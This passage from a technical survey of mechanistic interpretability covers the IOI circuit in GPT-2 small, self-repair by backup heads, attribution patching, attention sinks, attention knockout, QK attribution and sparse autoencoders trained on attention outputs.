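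Wang and colleagues used this method in 2022 to find the heads that perform the IOI task in GPT-2 small, starting at the output and working backwards. Their altered prompts were the ones with three unrelated names. They first tested each head's direct route to the logits at the final "to". Only a few late heads had large effects. Altering heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. These three heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the final position, and their weights copy names in general. When the vector at a name token was passed through one of these heads' OV circuits and then the unembedding, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

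Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and altering them raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that lowering these scores limits the loss when the model would otherwise assign high probability to a wrong name.

Next they looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. By path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, John. At the final "to", these heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and they reduce the name movers' attention to John.

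The S-inhibition heads get their information from four earlier heads, which are active at the second "John". Two of these, the duplicate token heads, attend to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The induction heads rely on previous token heads, which record the preceding token at each position.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads through an ablation. Since most of these roles had several heads, they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. After a surprisingly small drop of 5%, they repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found new heads writing the name. They kept the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them,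 and two favour John.

The finished circuit has 26 heads. With all other heads mean-ablated, it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers falls short by only 0.1, so it scores better on faithfulness even though it omits heads that can take over the task. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. The results were close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a search for bad cases found sets where the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

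The circuit also leaves all MLPs in place. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so they must contribute something that the circuit doesn't describe.

One prediction from the circuit did hold up. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating Mary's name as well as John's should cause more errors. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred John 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead.

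### How much later components make up for

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the backups came from dropout. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the top token's score, with the total effect, which is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and the rest of the model responds.

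For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later components. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

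Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's own direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, in models of several families and sizes. But the amount varied enormously from one token to the next, from almost none to so much that the model overcompensated and its prediction improved. No fixed correction can therefore convert the result of an ablation into a head's real contribution.

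Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that is left. Suppose the right token's score is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the rescaling multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02, the new score is 14.79. The head then seems to have contributed only 0.21, although no later head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

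Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron with the largest compensating effect made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases where that direct effect was large.

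Such cancellation is common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The correction also grew or shrank with the earlier layer's output, so weakening that output would automatically reduce the correction. However, GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the IOI backups.

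Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is always a standing relationship of this sort, not a response triggered by the ablation. They place every ablation on a single scale, the dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the component's value on the actual prompt, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For the head that wrote 10.5 on the actual prompt and 9.5 on a John prompt, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and resampling from the John prompt is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −20, far outside the range of −1 to 1 that the two prompts span.

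They then varied the dose in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. As the dose to these neurons changed, the contribution $E$ of a later unit $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise, but that pattern did not appear. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

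New measurements of the IOI backups are consistent with much of this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the combined direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already contributing before the ablation, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that these heads account for much of the repair.

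It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared full ablation of the heads that retrieve an answer in Pythia-410M with cutting only their direct route to selected later heads. Heads that suppress whatever the model is about to predict did so less when they lost this direct input. The backup heads barely changed, although they had responded to full ablation, so their response must depend on something else that full ablation alters, such as the outputs of components between the retrieval heads and the backup heads.

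### Attribution patching, a fast estimate

Patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs for each pair of prompts, and patching every neuron takes tens of thousands. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from derivatives. For an activation $a$,

$$\Delta\text{LD} \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a}$$

with the derivative taken in the clean run. Two ordinary runs supply the activations, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, supplies all the slopes at once.

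The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the clean value to the corrupted one. In the earlier example, the neuron's output has a slope of 1 when the head's output is 10.5. The estimated drop of 0.5 for mean ablation is exact. For zero ablation, the estimated drop is 10.5, but the real drop is 2.5 because the neuron's output can't go below zero.

Backups cause a different error. If two heads output 4 and 3.9 and the logit difference equals the larger output, its slope with respect to the second head is zero, so the estimate gives that head no importance. The estimate also predicts that removing the first head would lower the logit difference by 4, when the actual drop is 0.1.

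Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores identify the eight IOI backup heads. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The best attribution method applied to the intact model reached 0.665. Their own method, which measures how much a head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed, reached 0.941. Comparing attribution before and after removing the name movers reached 0.938. For finding these backups, looking only at the intact model is therefore a much bigger problem than using a derivative.

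*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a much worse result. For the six layers of a Pythia-70m model, attribution patching's predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects of mean ablation. In three of five tiny transformers, the correlation was negative. However, McCann measured the effect on the training loss, which is nearly flat in a fully trained model, so the slopes are small and noisy. Attribution patching may do better on a logit difference, which need not be flat there.

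McCann recommends integrated gradients, which average the slope over many points between the two values. With 32 points, the correlation on Pythia-70m rose to 0.98. A high correlation is expected, because with enough points the method must reproduce the ablation effect exactly. McCann's version also needs a separate set of 32 derivative calculations for each component, while a direct ablation takes a single run, so the method is useful for checking an approximation but doesn't save time.

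### States that no prompt produces

All these methods can put the model into a state that no input would cause. Training does not prepare a model for such states, so its response may have little to do with how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation produces some self-repair as a side effect, though they had first thought that self-repair was learned.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some departures from a model's natural activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including replacing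 activations with SAE reconstructions.

Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that don't affect later layers. Others can activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the experiment seems to confirm a false explanation. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. The penalty preserved accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it applies only to methods that learn which part of an activation to swap, so it doesn't help with plain ablation.

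*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations that are far from the usual distribution. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the original effect, and pernicious otherwise. The pernicious label is useful as a warning but unreliable as a conclusion, because a large effect may be genuine. The default cutoff, a distance of 2 standard deviations, also looks too strict, because ordinary activations in a space with hundreds of dimensions are typically much further than that from the mean unless the distance is rescaled.

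For a better control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed GPT-2's output about as much as removing the name movers. Removing the 16 best-matched sets did not expose the backups, and the ranking score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Holding the normalisation fixed made the backups stand out more, with a score of 0.983. So the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, and neither general disruption nor rescaling explains this response. However, the sets were matched on how much their removal changed the output, not on how unnatural it made the internal state.

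The dose experiments by Ahmad and colleagues address that gap for the true-or-false task. The response changed linearly with dose between −1 and 1, which is within the range that the paired prompts produce, so at least some compensation occurs without extreme values. Outside that range, the response levelled off. The objection is therefore most serious for zero ablation of components with large constant outputs, and much less serious for effects that appear gradually within the natural range.

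### What a part does

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a component matters, not what it computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and give an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only for a while. The immediate effect comes partly from disruption elsewhere in the brain, so it doesn't show what the region itself does.

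In the IOI circuit, altering a name mover, an S-inhibition head or an induction head can lower the logit difference, so a drop alone doesn't show whether a head copies a name or controls where another head attends. Wang and colleagues identified the name movers' role by testing what their OV circuits copy. They identified the S-inhibition heads' role by patching those heads' outputs, which shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

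## How information moves, read from attention

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend. A separate set of weights determines what the name movers copy. To explain any attention head, researchers therefore must work out both why it attends where it does and what it adds to the residual stream.

### The QK and OV circuits

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream vector by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. In GPT-2 small, each of these has 64 entries, while the residual stream has 768. The head then compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at every position $i$ up to and including $t$:

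$$s_{t,i} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_O W_V x_i$$

$s_{t,i}$ is the attention score, $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in the query. The matrix $W_O$ turns the weighted sum of values into a vector the size of the residual stream.

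Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising all three scores by 5 would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the four matrices act only in pairs. The scores depend on the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, called the QK circuit, and what the head copies depends on $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit. Two heads can have similar QK circuits and opposite OV circuits, as the name movers and the negative name movers do.

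The OV circuit is easier to analyse than the QK circuit. With the attention weights held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so one can trace each part of the output back to a source position. The QK circuit is harder because it multiplies vectors from two positions together, and the softmax then makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others.

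### How an earlier head writes what a later head looks for

Induction heads continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has now appeared again, an induction head raises the score of "B". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally".

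For this to work, a head at the second "Aunt" has to attend to "Sally". But the embedding of "Sally" contains no information about the word before it, so the model needs at least two heads in different layers:

1. At "Sally", a previous token head attends one position back and adds "the previous token was Aunt" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query encodes the current token. Its key at "Sally" encodes what the previous token head wrote there. The two match, so the score is high.
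3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", where it raises the score of that name as the next word.

Researchers call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's key. In Q-composition it enters the query, which is how the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. In V-composition it enters the value, so the later head passes it on. This is how the S-inhibition heads receive the signal that "John" is a repeat.

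Models often have several induction heads that look redundant. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two in GPT-2 small, heads 5.1 and 5.5. They measured each head's average attention to the token that should come next in a repeated sequence. When only one preceding token matched, this was about 0.7 for head 5.5 but under 0.3 for head 5.1. When two or more matched, head 5.1's average also rose above 0.7. They then took real text with a longer match and replaced one of the matching tokens with a random one, so that only one preceding token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. The two heads therefore have related but different functions. Head 5.1 responds mainly to longer matches, which are better evidence that the text is repeating.

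### The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction

Attention weights are easy to display as a heatmap over the text, and for years many researchers treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption on classifiers that predate today's language models. Most were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the classifier predicts from the result.

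Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of importance: the derivative of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. On sentences from film reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.4 and 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings. They also searched for very different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative review, the original weights were high for "waste" and the alternative weights were high for "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 both times.

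In the same year, Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* set attention weights in trained classifiers to zero and checked whether the predictions changed. Higher weights tended to matter more, but rankings based on derivatives often predicted the effects better than the weights did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. And the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

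- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On a news classification task, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, barely moved (0.964 to 0.960). Attention contributes almost nothing there, so changing the weights on that task can't show much.
- They retrained the classifiers from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one medical task, they already varied a lot for patients without the condition.
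- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews from IMDb, it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This succeeded, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found. When the simpler network used these weights on the IMDb reviews, its score dropped to 0.700.

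The results are reasonably consistent. Learned attention weights contain information about which words matter, but a classifier can often reach the same prediction with quite different weights. A heatmap is therefore useful for forming hypotheses, but it is poor evidence that the highlighted words caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. They concluded that their results should worry anyone who uses attention as the only faithful explanation.

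When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and derivatives on the film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to 0.7. A likely reason is that a BiLSTM's vector for "was" also contains information about nearby words, so attending to "was" can bring in information about "waste". The same mixing happens in a transformer. After a few layers, the vector at a token contains information from many earlier tokens, and an attention weight on that token doesn't show which of that information the head used.

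Later work tried to correct raw attention weights so that they could serve as explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes a proposal that also accounts for the size of the vector that the head copies from each position. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal case against attention was wrong and that one can isolate an "efficient" part of the attention matrix that has a causal role in the output.

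### Attention sinks

Another reason not to read attention weights directly is that in many transformer heads, most of the weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It appears in heatmaps as a vertical stripe at the start of the text, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes as the same for all kinds of content. Sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), so they can't depend on what the first token means.

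In Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2, where the vector at that token also becomes very large. An experiment in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed one early MLP's output suggests that the two changes are causally linked.

*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits the usual explanation to work from 2023. The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is always available, and if the OV circuit also turns its vector into something small, attending to it nearly switches the head off. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a token whose copied vector has length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a token whose copied vector has length 5 contributes a vector of length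 0.5, so someone reading only the weights would be wrong about which token contributes more.

Some newer designs use gates that let a head suppress its output directly, which reduces the need for a sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks that look alike can come from different computations, so a head with a sink may not be idle.

A head can use a sink to count. Suppose the sink is the first token, and it gets the same score as every occurrence of "games", while all other tokens score far lower. With one occurrence of "games", half the weight goes to that word. With two occurrences it is two-thirds, and with three it is three-quarters. The head's output therefore grows with the count, which would be impossible without the sink, because "games" would get all the weight every time. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman,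 Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to be more active the more often "games" has appeared. The paper does not show that the head behind this feature counts with a sink, but the mechanism is simple enough to be available from the first layer on.

### Attention knockout

To test whether the model needs the information that an attention pattern seems to move, researchers can block the connection. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a method called attention knockout, which sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax:

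$$s_{t,i} \to -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{t,i} = 0$$

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" studies how GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In one stretch of layers at a time (nine layers in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), the researchers blocked every head at the final position from attending either to the subject, "Beats Music", or to the other words, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

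Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation, such as "is owned by", before information about the subject.

To see what the subject's vector contains by the time the final position reads it, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for output words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject on average. They found that early MLPs add most of this information and that attention heads in the upper layers then extract the answer. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions.

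This account may not apply to every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of whole attention layers and MLPs. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs to factual recall at the subject's last token.

Knockout is a causal test, but its results need careful interpretation. The softmax redistributes the blocked weight, so part of the effect may come from reading more of the remaining positions. For example, if three positions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25. Knockout also blocks only the direct route. If an earlier layer has already copied information about "Beats Music" to the word "owned", the final position can still get it from there. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. A large drop shows that the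 connection matters, but not why the heads attended to the subject.

### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores in terms of SAE features. Suppose an SAE writes the residual stream at the query position as a sum of directions $d_m$ with coefficients $u_m$, and at the key position as a sum of directions $d_n$ with coefficients $v_n$. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

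$$s = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} u_m v_n\, \frac{d_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_n}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \;+\; \text{terms that involve a bias or an SAE error}$$

The fraction depends only on the weights and the two directions. It measures how strongly the two features interact in this head, and the coefficients show how active each feature is on the prompt.

For a made-up example, take an induction head at the second "Aunt". The query has the features "a name comes next", with coefficient 2, and "the current word is Aunt", with coefficient 1. The key at "Sally" has the features "first name", with coefficient 3, and "follows Aunt", with coefficient 2. Suppose the four interaction strengths are 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 1.5:

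| Query feature | Key feature "first name" (3) | Key feature "follows Aunt" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "the current word is Aunt" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 |

The four terms add up to 5.8. If the head's actual score is 6.2, the other 0.4 comes from biases and reconstruction errors. The method then ranks the terms by size. Here the head appears to combine a general search for names with a specific search for whatever followed "Aunt".

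Kamath and colleagues found a mixture like this on the real prompt. The important heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. They then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of selected heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads to get this result, partly because other heads compensated by changing where they attended. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. Self-repair therefore affects where heads attend as well as what they write.

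When the model is asked to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others do so if they don't. The model doesn't seem to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the question. "Yellow" and "banana" features together raised the attention scores of the first group of heads and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

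Kamath and colleagues also tested a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). Some heads had "opposite" features in their queries, and suppressing these made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "grand". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar case in a model with sparse attention, where the OV circuits of a few heads turned a representation of "large" into one of "small".

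### Why the other positions lost

QK attribution explains a score before the softmax, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose the text in the made-up example also mentions a friend called Tom. His position has the "first name" feature at the same strength but not "follows Aunt", so his score is 3.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.8. The score for "Sally" is 3.4 higher, which makes its weight about 30 times Tom's. All of that difference comes from the "follows Aunt" column. The term for names in general is one of the two largest for "Sally", but it is the same for Tom, so it can't explain why the head attends more to "Sally".

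Adding a sink with a score of 9 lowers the weight on "Sally" to about 0.06, although the token's score and its breakdown don't change. An analyst can calculate attributions for every position and compare them by hand, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

Friedman and colleagues studied one form of this competition in GPT-2 small by looking for "distractors", which draw attention away from a token that would otherwise activate a feature. For instance, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it attracts some of the attention and the feature becomes less active. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a feature's basic pattern also contained a distractor, depending on the layer. In the first layer, adding more copies of a distracting word suppressed the feature further. Texts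 that strongly activate a feature tend not to contain its distractors, so a label based on those texts would miss them.

QK attribution also inherits the SAE's weaknesses. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. But they couldn't fully trace how the model had computed that feature, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

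Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) broke up attention scores without an SAE in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They collected queries, along with keys that matched them in one chosen property and keys that didn't. For each query-key pair, they multiplied every entry of the query by every entry of the key. They then averaged the results within each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the part of the interaction due to the chosen property, and a standard matrix decomposition shows which directions it occupies.

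Researchers tried this in Llama 3.1 8B on prompts like "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about where the jam is. Some heads used both the object's identity and its position in the list. Position took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping both parts between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. Some of the score remained unexplained. Researchers also have to choose the property in advance, so the method can only test a guess they already have about a head.

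### Four heads in HeadVis

Explaining one score on one prompt doesn't establish what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool from Anthropic for studying a head across a wide range of text. The tool shows where the head attends, groups its queries, keys and outputs by similarity, and calculates QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens. The researchers used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

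One head performs **fuzzy induction**, continuing patterns that match only loosely. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the attention score pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction.

An earlier study of how the model breaks lines had identified a head that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. HeadVis showed that the head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate groups in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The attributions suggested that the year behaviour covers every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested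 the years directly in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

**Answer selection.** The head that picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions has a broader role, and none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, too, it attends to content that other features mark as relevant and copies it. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key weights map several of them to similar keys, even though they are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job in all these cases, but they have no description of that job precise enough to test on every example.

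**Same-set suppression.** This head attends between places, often to the one that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's query and key weights produce this pattern. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the weights transform these vectors, the similarity is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero.

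On ordinary text, the same head was much harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". QK attribution revealed a Zambia feature at the "a". An earlier head had written it there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, so this is another case of K-composition. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median was 0.27. Knowing the token at a position can therefore be of little help in explaining why a head attends there.

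Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's role on one task rarely matches its role on general text. The earlier label for the line-width head described one of its three unrelated jobs, and the label for the answer-selection head described a special case of a broader job. Similarly, Wang and colleagues showed what the heads in the IOI circuit do on one kind of sentence, so names such as "name mover" may not describe what those heads do elsewhere. HeadVis, however, examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it would miss a rule that depends on competition between keys, such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

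### SAEs trained on attention outputs

Four hand-picked heads can't show how common such multiple roles are. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tried to assess all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained one SAE on the concatenated outputs of the layer's twelve heads, before $W_O$ combines them. Each head's output has 64 entries, so the concatenated vector has 768. Every SAE direction therefore has one slice per head, and the relative size of a slice roughly measures how much that head contributes to the feature.

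They read the ten features to which each head contributed most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that at least 90% of the heads perform several tasks. They checked one case without SAEs. The features for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits and also completes web addresses. On separate test sets for the two tasks, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

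The 90% figure may not be a true minimum, despite the "at least", because ten features can look unrelated to a person and still serve one general purpose, as the answer-selection head suggests. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some single-role heads for this reason. On the other hand, a head whose ten features are related could still have a second role that appears further down the list.

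A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network to imitate an attention layer by moving each feature with its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the network needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as evidence that some features are spread across heads. But Luger and colleagues, from the same team, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of this in a real language model.

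Wang and colleagues had found that in the IOI task, the model relies more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself. They had not found how the model represents that position, which SAEs trained on attention outputs later helped to explain. Kissane and colleagues removed the features in the layer 5 SAE one at a time and found three that clearly affected the choice of name. All three were active on repeated names, and they depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". On the Mary prompt, the useful signal would then be that the repeated name came after "and", rather than that it was in fourth place.

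They tested this without the SAE by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against a baseline with those outputs set to zero. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%. The exact percentages depend on the zero baseline, but the comparison between them doesn't, and it rules out a simple count of positions or names as the signal. Almost half of the effect survived without "and", so the result doesn't show that the signal depends on that word alone.

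These SAEs show what attention layers write, but not why the heads attend where they do. Kissane and colleagues left the QK circuits for later work, and Jermyn and colleagues considered them the main unsolved problem in understanding attention.

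## Testing sparse features by ablation

Researchers can use an SAE to intervene on a model as well as to describe it. They remove one feature while the model runs and measure how the output changes. This tests whether the feature affects the output, but not whether its label is accurate.

### Removing one feature and nothing else

The model runs as usual up to the SAE's layer. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into coefficients, and the researcher sets the coefficient of one feature $j$ to zero. The decoder turns the edited list back into a vector. The researcher then adds the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ and lets the model continue from the result:

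$$\tilde{x} = (\hat{x} - z_j d_j) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - z_j d_j$$

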